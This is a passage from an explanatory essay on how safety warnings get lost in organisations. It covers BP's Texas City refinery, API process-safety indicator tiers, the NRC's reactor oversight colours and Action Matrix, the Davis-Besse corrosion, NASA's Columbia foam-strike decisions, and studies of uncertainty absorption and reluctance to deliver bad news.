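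Some of those signs were obvious. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 people had died at the refinery, about one every 16 months, and there had been many releases of hazardous material. A yearly injury rate shows little of this history, because it covers only one year and can give a death no more weight than a broken wrist.

At the CSB's urging, BP also commissioned its own review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's US refineries. Izundu, reporting on the 374-page review in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's finding that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel accepted that the improvement in personal safety was real and significant, so the injury figures were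 probably accurate, but BP's executives drew the wrong conclusion from them.

BP had little to gain from paying for criticism this severe, so its funding of the panel is less of a concern than it would normally be. The panel's remit is a more important limit, because it did not include finding the root causes of the explosion, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The CSB's investigation is the better source on those causes, but the panel's finding of "material deficiencies" across the five refineries shows that the problem went beyond one badly run site.

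### Audits and a survey

BP's audits gave it better information about process safety than the injury rate did. According to Claims Journal (2007), the CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said in March 2007 that BP's executives and directors had either never received these audits or had not acted on them. She said that BP often assessed risks at its refineries but concentrated on personal safety.

If the audits never reached the board, BP needed a better way of passing them up. But if directors received them and did nothing, more audits would not have helped, and BP needed directors who could tell a serious finding from a routine one. The CSB addressed both problems by recommending that BP appoint a board member with expertise in process safety and that senior executives improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators.

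About two months before the Texas City explosion, a consulting firm, the Telos Group, also reported that many workers it surveyed at the site feared a catastrophic accident. BP did not halt operations in response. The workers knew the equipment and were describing a risk that the injury rate did not measure. Such surveys are still awkward for managers to use, because fear is hard to measure and people may exaggerate it.

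### Why fewer injuries can accompany more danger

The standard US injury rate is the number of recordable injuries multiplied by 200,000, about the number of hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divided by the hours worked. Suppose a refinery's 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours a year and have 20 recordable injuries, for a rate of 1.0. If managers then run a campaign on gloves, ladders and driving that cuts injuries to 10, the rate drops to 0.5.

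In the same year, the managers put off repairs to alarms and level gauges, and the annual chance of a major explosion rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In 99 years out of 100, the injury rate will still show only the benefits of the campaign. An explosion that injures 180 people would add 9.0 to the rate, but too late to serve as a warning.

Adding the expected injuries from explosions to the rate in advance would not help much. A 1% chance of an explosion that adds 9.0 to the rate raises the expected rate by 0.09. With around 10 ordinary injuries a year, chance alone typically moves the rate up or down by about 0.16, so the increase would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

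Tracking injuries still has some value, because the same managers, budgets and habits affect both personal and process safety. A site where people ignore rules about ladders may well ignore rules about valves. But the link weakens when a company makes a special effort on only one kind of safety, as the Baker panel found BP had done.

### Four tiers of warning

The CSB also wanted the industry to agree on better indicators. According to its *Status Change Summary*, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association with nearly 400 member firms, and the United Steelworkers, the industry's main union, to lead the work on a voluntary standard. That standard, API Recommended Practice 754, came out in April 2010 and grew out of definitions in a 2007 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), according to the Center's later guide, *Process Safety Metrics*.

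API's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Tier | What a site counts | Example | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with more serious consequences | A leak catches fire and kills a worker | Nationwide public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | A smaller leak causes a minor injury | Nationwide public reporting |
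| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises until an automatic shutdown stops it | Internal use at the site |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Staff miss the deadline for testing an alarm | Internal use at the site |

The lower tiers are useful mainly because they produce more events. Suppose a site averages one Tier 1 event every two years and 100 Tier 3 events a year, and worse maintenance doubles both rates. The chance of a year with no Tier 1 event falls only from 61% to 37%, so in more than a third of years the Tier 1 count would show no sign of the problem. Tier 3 events rise from about 25 a quarter to about 50. Chance typically moves a count of 25 up or down by 5, so managers would notice the change within three months.

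This works only if the tiers share causes. A rise in overdue paperwork may have nothing to do with the chance of a fire. The lower tiers also depend more on what staff choose to record. A fatal fire is hard to leave out of the figures, but a technician can easily omit a brief pressure rise, particularly if her manager's bonus depends on a low count. If Tier 3 events halve, the site may have become safer or its staff may be reporting fewer of them. The number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 releases would show which, but only slowly.

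The standard's division between public and internal tiers creates a further difficulty, because the frequent signals are meant for the individual site. A board that looks only at publishable figures sees the rare events and misses most of the early warnings. National comparisons of Tiers 3 and 4 would mislead, since sites have different equipment and record different things, but directors can follow each site's own trend over time and ask about the sites where it is getting worse.

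The 2016 edition of API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* already had all four tiers. API told the CSB about a third edition in November 2021, more than 14 years after the CSB's report, and there is now a fourth edition.

### Colours for a nuclear reactor

US nuclear plants report safety indicators every quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must respond to them. In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which covers seven areas it calls cornerstones, including the equipment that would limit an accident, emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security.

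The company that runs a plant sends the NRC the plant's performance indicators about 21 days after each quarter ends. Each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, depending on which thresholds it has crossed. One long-standing indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or just under ten months of continuous running. It has traditionally turned white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

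The NRC also gathers evidence through at least two resident inspectors at each site and visiting teams of specialists. When inspectors or specialists find a fault in how the company runs the plant, NRC staff rate its importance for safety using the same four colours. The NRC intends the thresholds for indicators and inspections to have a similar meaning, so that a white indicator and a white finding lead it to consider a similar range of actions.

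The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) defines green as very low safety significance, white as low, yellow as moderate and red as high. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) described white as "low to moderate" and yellow as "substantial". Anyone comparing a yellow finding from 2025 with one from late 2026 should check which description applied to each.

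The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix instead of averaging the colours. It assigns each plant to a column, and the table sets out the response in advance.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Who meets the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green, apart from any white findings the company identified itself | Baseline programme | Nobody, beyond routine contact |
| 2 | One or more other whites | Baseline plus a check on the causes | A branch chief or division director |
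| 3 | One yellow | A broader extra inspection | The head of the NRC region, or a delegate |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | A still broader one, which covers safety culture | The NRC's top staff official or deputy, and later the commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely | The NRC orders a shutdown | The top staff official or deputy, and the commissioners |

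One yellow result puts a plant in Column 3 no matter how many green ones it has, so good results can't hide a bad one the way they did in the worked example's average.

The fixed responses save officials from arguing about each plant from scratch and make it harder for a company to negotiate. The NRC still leaves some room for judgement. Column 5 has no formula, and regional staff can ask to depart from the response for any column. The executive director for operations, the top staff official in the table, must approve every departure and tell the commissioners about it.

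### One plant over a year

The table shows how the rules in force since 14 May 2026 apply to a fictional plant. It assumes that every problem has a separate cause, because the NRC counts a fault only once if it produces both an indicator and a finding. It also assumes that the company has not yet passed any of the follow-up inspections.

| Quarter | What happens | What counts | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
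| 1 | An indicator for emergency equipment turns white | 1 white | 2 |
| 2 | That indicator returns to green, NRC inspectors make two white findings on the same kind of equipment, and the company reports another white finding itself | 3 whites | 2 |
| 3 | Inspectors make a yellow finding | 3 whites, 1 yellow | 3 |
| 4 | Inspectors make a second yellow finding | 3 whites, 2 yellows | 4 |

In the second quarter, the original indicator has recovered but still counts. The NRC replaces it with a white finding that stays open until inspectors are satisfied that the company has dealt with the cause. Without this finding, one good quarter could take the plant out of Column 2 before anyone had checked the repair.

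The fourth white problem doesn't count because the company found it, but NRC inspectors will still review it before closing it. Until this year, three white problems in the same cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3, so the other three would have put this plant there in the second quarter. The head of the region, or a delegate, would then have met the company's senior managers one quarter earlier.

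By the fourth quarter, the company must commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC expects it to meet the commissioners within about six months. The NRC also sets out the company's promised improvements in a letter. Even after every finding is closed, the plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that the company has done what the letter requires.

The formal process can take months. If the white indicator in the first quarter reflects a failure in early January, the company reports it around 21 April. NRC staff review it within five weeks of the quarter's end and normally send a letter within another two weeks, so the letter may go out in mid-May, more than four months after the failure. Resident inspectors may know about the failure the same day, and the region can plan its response before the quarter ends, but the plant's official column changes only once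 the final data are in.

A plant's column can also change retrospectively, so a quarter's first published result isn't always final. Suppose the company had resolved the first yellow finding in October, and inspectors had raised the second problem at a meeting in December without yet deciding its colour. If NRC staff settled on yellow the following spring, they would count it from 1 October, when the first finding was still open. The plant would be in Column 4 from that date, although anyone who checked in January would have seen a better result. This rule seems fair, because otherwise a company could benefit from a slow decision.

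Regional managers review each plant at a year-end meeting, with 20 minutes to an hour set aside for each. They work from an agenda for plants that stayed in Columns 1 and 2 all year, and from a written performance summary for any that spent a quarter or more in a worse column. Plants rated well on the matrix therefore get a shorter document as well as fewer inspections.

### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

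In early 2002, when the process was less than two years old, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the reactor, had leaked and corroded through the steel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the water.

*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the discovery surprised the NRC and the industry, and mentions only two earlier cases, both from 1987. The plant's colour ratings that winter had not alerted anyone to the degradation of the vessel head.

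An indicator based on leakage would have had difficulty detecting the damage at Davis-Besse. The plant's licence allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the actual leakage stayed well below that. An indicator that turned white at half the permitted amount would have remained green while the acid corroded the steel. The limit may be sensible for detecting a pipe that is about to break, but damage from a slow leak depends on where the water goes and how long it stays there.

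The experts had relied on similar reasoning. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993, nine years before the damage at Davis-Besse was found, the industry considered whether undetected leaks could badly corrode a vessel head. The industry concluded that this was unlikely because someone would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed. At Davis-Besse, the leak did not provide the early warning they expected.

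An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It said the damage occurred because the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had failed to follow up on relevant experience, the owner had not made sure that safety problems got enough attention, and the NRC had failed to integrate "known or available information" into its assessments of the plant's safety. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records 51 recommendations in September 2002, of which senior managers endorsed all but two.

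In the NRC's defense, it never meant a green indicator to show that the whole plant was safe. Its baseline inspections cover areas that the indicators miss or cover only partly, and a regulator needs people on site to find problems like a corroded vessel head.

However, this second line of defence had also failed, because the task force's third reason was that the NRC had relevant information and did not put it together. Boric acid had been building up on the vessel head and clogging air filters in the reactor building, and inspectors knew about some of this. An inspector who saw only a clogged filter could take it for a maintenance nuisance. A corrosion specialist who heard about both the filters and the deposits might have asked to see the bare metal. More inspections would have helped only if the inspectors had known what to look for or whom to tell.

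More recent figures also give only weak support to the idea that inspectors routinely find what the indicators miss. NRC staff reviewed the 84 findings above green between 2015 and 2024. About 65% came to light by themselves or through inspections after an event, follow-up of the companies' own event reports, or yearly samples by resident inspectors. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The NRC's scheduled team inspections of reactor equipment seem to have produced few or none. Those inspections may still be worthwhile, since companies that expect one have a reason to fix things beforehand, and small faults caught early don't become white findings.

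### Fewer inputs since 2026

The changes to the Action Matrix came from pressure to make oversight cheaper. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to look for efficiencies, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on reactor owners while responding to credible risks. The commissioners approved the new treatment of white findings on 26 January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The NRC (2026) still listed the resulting rules as current on 28 August.

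Staff argued that white problems are not serious enough to add up to a Column 3 response, and that no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015. This is decent evidence that dropping the rule will change little in practice. But it also means that keeping the rule would have added little burden, and companies may have worked harder to avoid a third white because they knew what would follow. The best argument for counting whites together is that several modest faults in one area can share a deeper cause. The NRC still expects a company with several whites in the same cornerstone to look for a common cause.

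Discounting white findings that a company identifies itself should encourage companies to look for problems. Staff estimate that about a fifth of white findings in the past decade would have qualified, although it is often unclear from old inspection reports who found the problem first. The discount also makes the public columns less informative, because a plant with three such findings now appears in Column 1 beside a plant with none, and readers have to open the inspection reports to tell them apart.

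The NRC has also simplified how it looks for patterns among minor findings. Inspectors used to label a finding with one of 23 underlying causes. They now choose among three broad areas: human performance, how well staff find and fix problems, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. If a site collects 20 findings in the first area or 12 in the second within a year, the NRC records a "theme" and monitors it. The change should reduce arguments about labels, but it will also make it harder to see when several findings share a specific cause, such as poor written procedures.

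In March 2026, another decision in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) series approved changes to baseline inspections and to the test for whether an issue is serious enough to record as a finding. NRC staff stress that companies must still correct any breach of the rules that inspectors identify. But if inspectors record fewer minor findings, a site with the same problems as before will take longer to reach the thresholds of 20 or 12 findings. The commissioners had already told staff to reconsider those thresholds or propose another objective test.

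The commissioners used to hold a public meeting every year on the results of the senior managers' review. Now they hold a separate meeting only if a plant is in Column 4, has spent at least three years in Column 3, or is in a special process for troubled plants that have shut down. Only two plants had entered Column 3 since 2016, so many years may pass without such a meeting. Staff will still send the commissioners a yearly paper on how well the oversight process works.

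A larger revision is under way. In 2025, NRC staff planned to re-examine every performance indicator for the first time since 2006 and develop new ones from data that plants now collect. They would then reduce or drop inspections in areas that the new indicators cover well. It can be hard to judge which areas an indicator covers well. At Davis-Besse, the industry and the NRC had both mistakenly believed that leak detection covered the vessel head.

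The commissioners want data to support any cuts, and want the process to keep finding declines in safety as early as possible. That will be hard to show quickly. The 84 findings above green amount to about eight a year across the US industry. If the number fell to five after a reduction in inspections, the NRC could not tell from the count whether plants had improved, inspectors had missed more, or the drop was due to chance.

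## What NASA's managers were told before the Columbia accident

At Davis-Besse, several people had pieces of the evidence, but nobody put them together. NASA did better at first with the space shuttle *Columbia*. Its staff noticed a possible threat the day after launch, and a team of engineers spent a week studying it. But the managers in charge of the flight heard the team's conclusion without most of the engineers' doubts.

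*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered the damaged wing and melted its aluminium structure. The shuttle broke up and the crew died. The best account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which draws on more than 200 formal interviews and 30,000 documents.

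Tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon protected its leading edge. The fatal hole was in the leading edge, but most of NASA's analysis during the flight concerned the tiles.

Film analysts saw the strike first. A Debris Assessment Team then studied it and briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support for the flight. The manager of that room reported to the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, which could change the mission. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, a NASA official said that "the important things" from such briefings go on to the Mission Management Team, so the staff in between had to judge what was important.

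### A large strike and no clear picture

The film analysts found the strike on 17 January. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and none of their cameras showed the impact clearly. One camera that might have helped was out of focus because its lens had been badly maintained. The analysts sent a report and video clips to engineers and managers across NASA. Their chair, Bob Page, also asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit.

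By that afternoon, before any damage analysis had started, senior managers had told the Mission Evaluation Room that their concern was low. Staff there wrote in a handover note that if the debris was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem". They recorded the strike but did not mention that nobody could see what damage, if any, it had done.

Managers had some reason to be calm, because foam had come off the tank on most flights and every shuttle it hit had landed safely. Three months before *Columbia*'s flight, a large piece had struck one of the booster rockets. At the review before the first launch after that strike, officials objected to a claim that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue and insisted that it was an "accepted risk". NASA defines an accepted risk as a threat that remains but is tolerable, and "no safety-of-flight issue" as no threat to the crew or vehicle. According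 to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers still began *Columbia*'s flight believing that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue.

### A damage model far outside its test data

The Debris Assessment Team included engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance. Over the weekend of 18 January, Boeing analysts estimated the foam's size, speed and angle, and their estimates later proved remarkably accurate. One of them then ran Crater, a formula for how deeply debris cuts into a tile:

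depth of damage = 0.0195 × length^0.45 × diameter^0.55 × foam density^0.27 × (speed − threshold speed)^(2/3) ÷ (tile strength^(1/4) × tile density^(1/6))

The length and diameter are those of the piece of foam. The speed is the component of the foam's velocity perpendicular to the tile, and the threshold is the speed needed to break the tile's coating.

The formula was reliable only for debris like the pieces engineers had used to test it. The table compares those limits with the values for *Columbia*.

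| | Tested or validated range | *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the tested range, but its size was not. The Board's best estimate of its volume, 1,200 cubic inches, is 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, which was 3 cubic inches. During the flight, the team believed the ratio was 640, which matches its larger estimate of 1,920 cubic inches (20 × 16 × 6 inches).

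In the Crater formula, the predicted depth of damage triples when the foam's diameter triples and its proportions stay the same. Nobody had tested whether that held above two inches. The analyst had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult Boeing's more experienced engineers in California.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But Crater was known to overpredict damage only for small debris, and the team had no test showing that the tougher layer would stop a piece this big.

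The engineers treated the leading edge similarly. They used a related formula, calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice, which predicted that debris would go through a panel if it hit at more than 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would hold. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

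The engineers themselves dropped the first caveats, before any manager had heard the results. Two calculations had pointed to possible penetration, and the team had set both aside mainly on judgement. This makes it harder to put all the blame on managers who would not listen.

### Three requests for pictures

The team knew its assessment was uncertain because it could not tell whether the damage was harmless or fatal without knowing where the foam had hit. Better pictures might have resolved this, and NASA staff asked for them three times.

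Page made the first request for images on 17 January. On 21 January, a United Space Alliance manager, Bob White, asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, what it would take to get them. Later that day Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed his own engineering managers. He wrote that without better images the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

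Austin and Hale both contacted the Defense Department, and on the morning of 22 January the military began to identify what it could use to take the pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Austin had told Ham about the calls, and she had tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked four managers, none of whom knew of one, but did not ask the Debris Assessment Team.

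Ham said she never learned of the requests for images (New York Times, 2003). The Board's account suggests that she knew about Austin's and Hale's calls but may not have known that the team analysing the strike wanted the images. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers who heard about it saw it as something an engineer wanted rather than an operational need.

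The reasons for the refusal also didn't reach the team clearly. The team thought managers had rejected its own request, but the managers were partly responding to the one that began with Page. A manager had also told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need. When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed pictures to show how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was serious enough.

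On 23 January, the team considered adding a slide to its presentation saying it still wanted images, then dropped the idea. This was probably the most important omission in the whole trail, because even a manager who read the entire finished presentation would not have learned from it that the engineers wanted more evidence.

### Two hours on 24 January

The team briefed Don McCormack, the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, at 7:00 the next morning. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team without the slides. The table shows what information remained at each step.

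| Time | Who told whom | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Debris Assessment Team to McCormack | No safety-of-flight issue found in five scenarios, with a sixth unfinished; great uncertainty about where the foam hit; Crater used far outside its test data |
| 8:00 | McCormack to the Mission Management Team | Possibly significant tile damage, but no burn-through; one case unfinished; "a lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle |
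| Same meeting | Ham, summing up | No safety-of-flight issue, only repairs after landing |
| 8:59 | Mission Evaluation Room log | Apparently no safety-of-flight issue; a good chance of tile repairs |
| Later | Official minutes of the meeting | Nothing about the strike |

McCormack passed on the uncertainty about the foam but left out the uncertainty about the model, Crater. He described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which was true but would have made the result sound more reliable than it was. Nobody at the meeting could have learned from his summary that the tool had never been tested on anything close to the foam's size.

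The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Several engineers at the 7:00 briefing felt that management had heard a stronger claim, that the analysis showed there was no such issue.

When McCormack mentioned significant tile damage, Ham asked what he meant, and he said the shuttle could lose an entire tile. She then asked whether this would affect only repairs after landing, and he agreed. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers trusted on tiles, also said he saw no safety problem, though some people listening by telephone could not hear him. Schomburg was not an expert on the leading-edge panels, and McCormack said only about one sentence about them. Spaceflight Now also found that the managers had discussed tiles almost exclusively, even though there was very little test data on how the panels would respond to a large piece of foam.

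Ham did later receive one missing qualification, that the analysis had continued after the briefing. Rocha wrote on 26 January that Ham probably thought the analysis was finished. McCormack told her about the continued work the next day, but by then the team had completed the sixth scenario and again found no safety-of-flight issue. Rocha and several other engineers agreed with that conclusion when asked on 27 January. They also knew that most of the structural engineers at Johnson Space Center still wanted pictures, but nobody told the Mission Management Team this.

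### How much did the slide matter?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of evidence, blamed much of this on the way the team used PowerPoint. The Board reproduced his analysis of one slide, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title is reassuring, and only in the last line, a sub-bullet, does the slide give the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests.

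Tufte also objected to the slide's vague wording. The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for things as different as a measurable error in a test, damage that could kill the crew, and the 640-fold gap in volume. The short phrases and nested bullet points left out the reasoning that would have connected that gap to the claim in the title. In a written report, the engineers would have had to explain why tests on tiny pieces of foam applied to a piece the size of a large cooler.

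The Board agreed that the slides had played down key assumptions and uncertainties. It also noted that the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, unlike NASA, did not accept PowerPoint briefings as a substitute for completed staff work. These are good reasons to ask for written analysis, but the dates make it hard to treat the slide as a main cause of the accident.

Managers cancelled the military pictures on 22 January, two days before the team presented its slides. On 23 January, a flight director told the crew there was "absolutely no concern for entry". At the 7:00 briefing the next day, the engineers said that Crater was far outside its test data, so McCormack did not have to learn this from the slide's small print. The Mission Management Team did not see the slide at its meeting. The slide was also about tiles, so even a perfect version would have contained little information about the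 panel that failed.

Managers had also received a clear warning in ordinary prose. On 22 January, Ham asked by email whether NASA could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin began his reply with "NO" and explained that foam damage could lead to a structural failure during re-entry. He named the leading-edge panels among the most critical areas. Ham and her colleagues understood that foam could in principle destroy a shuttle, but they did not reconsider whether to get pictures of the shuttle.

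A better slide on 24 January might still have come too late to save the crew. NASA later concluded that, with round-the-clock work, the shuttle *Atlantis* could have launched on a rescue mission by 10 February, and *Columbia*'s crew could have lasted until 15 February. But NASA assumed that astronauts would find the damage on a spacewalk on 20 January and start saving supplies then. A spacewalk on 25 January would have used up the five-day margin. Repairs in orbit were possible in theory, but NASA rated them high risk.

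The competing explanation is that rank, deadlines and the burden of proof mattered more than the slides. The evidence is strongest for the burden of proof. NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but the Board found that here they had to show it was unsafe. The demand for a "mandatory" need put this into practice on the day the managers cancelled the pictures. The reversed burden of proof also explains how so much uncertainty could count as reassurance, because when engineers must prove danger, an inconclusive analysis means the flight continues as planned.

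There is also good evidence that hierarchy mattered. Rocha wrote an email on 22 January saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Team members told investigators they feared ridicule for contradicting managers, which fits experiments showing that people are reluctant to pass on bad news. After hearing about the strike, Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group and his worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers.

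NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes a related explanation by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who uses "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's layers stop information from passing between them, even when nobody intends to hide it. The term fits the picture requests well. Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter on NASA's history, so her view and that chapter should not count as two independent findings.

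The evidence that schedule pressure influenced managers is less direct. NASA wanted to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and a serious foam problem would have delayed the next shuttle flight. Several of Ham's emails about foam concerned that flight rather than *Columbia*. She also worried that turning the shuttle for pictures would interrupt its experiments. But managers also said they did not want the pictures because nothing could be done about any damage. They never checked whether this was true. The Board says only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" their decisions.

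If NASA had required proof of safety, the team's uncertainty would have been a reason to get the pictures, whereas the managers would still have refused them if only the slide had changed. The format of the briefing and the burden of proof can reinforce each other, though, because people want a reassuring title when the only question is whether engineers have proved a danger.

### A second route upward

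The Board concluded that NASA's management practices caused the accident as much as the foam did. One of its main recommendations was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also determine what counted as an anomaly, so shuttle managers would no longer decide alone whether a foam strike was routine.

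NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. The Board found one official with roles at a space centre, in the shuttle programme and at NASA headquarters, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities. During *Columbia*'s flight, NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures and left the decision to the shuttle managers.

The Board pointed to three organisations with more independent checks, including the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies US Air Force rockets before launch. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups may also have differed in design, age and budget. The Navy's reactor programme, another of the three, gives people several routes for reporting a problem and expects its leaders to look for weaknesses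 themselves when nobody disagrees.

An authority of this kind could have helped Rocha. On 23 January he turned down an offer to pursue the pictures through Mission Control because he thought the shuttle managers would still have to approve them. With such an authority, he could have taken the request to someone who did not answer to those managers. The authority would not have corrected the engineers' own mistake about the leading edge, and it might have accepted their conclusion if that was all it heard.

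NASA accepted the Board's recommendations quickly, and SpaceRef later published a criticism that it had done so before properly assessing what they would involve. NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he delegated the power to individual engineers through formal warrants. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, NASA replaced the warrants with a system based in the engineering departments of its space centres.

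NASA's project rules still separate technical authority from programme management, with distinct authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can have the dispute taken up both the technical and management chains. Technical authority sits closer to the projects than the Board proposed, which probably gives its engineers better knowledge of the hardware but makes them somewhat less independent.

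The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing another crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of completing 22 flights safely would still have been about two in three.

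## Experiments on messages passed up a chain of people or models

The engineers who studied *Columbia*'s foam strike passed their conclusion up the chain but left out most of their doubts. James March and Herbert Simon called this pattern uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. People draw an inference from evidence, then pass on the inference instead of the evidence. The next reader can't easily judge whether the inference was sound, so she has to decide how much to trust whoever made it. Whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion therefore has a lot of influence, even if they are quite junior.

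Suppose five engineers each study one part of a machine, and each is 80% sure that a fault in that part is harmless. If all five tell their manager "harmless", she will probably conclude that the machine is safe. But if their judgements are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or 33%. The engineers didn't lie, but their manager needed their percentages to work out the risk.

### Losses that multiply with each level

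Uncertainty absorption can do damage in a single step. The economists Gordon Tullock, in 1965, and Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), focused more on the number of steps. They argued that each level of a hierarchy loses some of what passes through it, and that these losses compound. Williamson used the argument to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely.

If every level keeps a share *a* of what it receives, *n* levels keep *a*^*n*.

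| Share kept at each level | After 2 levels | After 5 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

If each of a company's five levels keeps 90% of what it receives, 59% is left at the top. Raising each level to 95% would leave 77%, slightly more than the 73% left by removing two levels.

The constant share is an assumption that keeps the algebra simple. In practice, the first person to summarise a long record may cut 99% of it, while the fourth changes a few words. People also choose what to cut, so they will usually report a death even when they omit a near miss. The formula also treats information loss as gradual, although a single warning is either passed on or lost. A lost warning can come back if someone further up opens the original record, an exception that the data processing inequality allows.

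Calvo et al. show in a theoretical model that loss of control across levels may limit a firm's size if employees can tell when someone is checking their work, but doesn't if they can't. Two firms with the same number of levels could therefore lose very different amounts of control, depending on how they supervise employees.

### Reluctance to deliver bad news

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, participants believed they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately about some very good news or, in the other version, some very bad news.

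The participants were more reluctant to pass on the bad version of the news, even though they had not caused it and had no obvious reason to expect a reward or punishment for delivering it. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

The MUM effect has held up fairly well. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), researchers had one woman in each of 165 pairs give the other good or bad news, and timed how long she took to respond. They found the effect among close friends as well as strangers. A dissertation by Dibble appears to describe the same experiment, in which the news was a high or low score on a fake test, so the two should probably not count as separate evidence.

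Communicating at a distance doesn't seem to make people much more willing to pass on bad news. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people in which the recipient contacted the messenger face to face, by text message or by email. Participants were most reluctant to share the news when it was bad, whichever channel the recipient used.

The results from the 165 pairs fit better with messengers worrying about how they would look, while those from the other experiment fit better with a private fear of distressing the recipient. An organisation that wants to hear more bad news needs to know which concern holds messengers back, because anonymous reporting protects the messenger's reputation but does not make the news less distressing for the recipient.

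People have some reason to worry that delivering bad news will hurt their reputation. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses, one who gave them a biopsy result and one who booked their next visit. When the result was bad, participants rated the first nurse as less likeable, but not the second. The effect was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. This is a concern for safety reporting because leaders most need to hear about unexpected problems.

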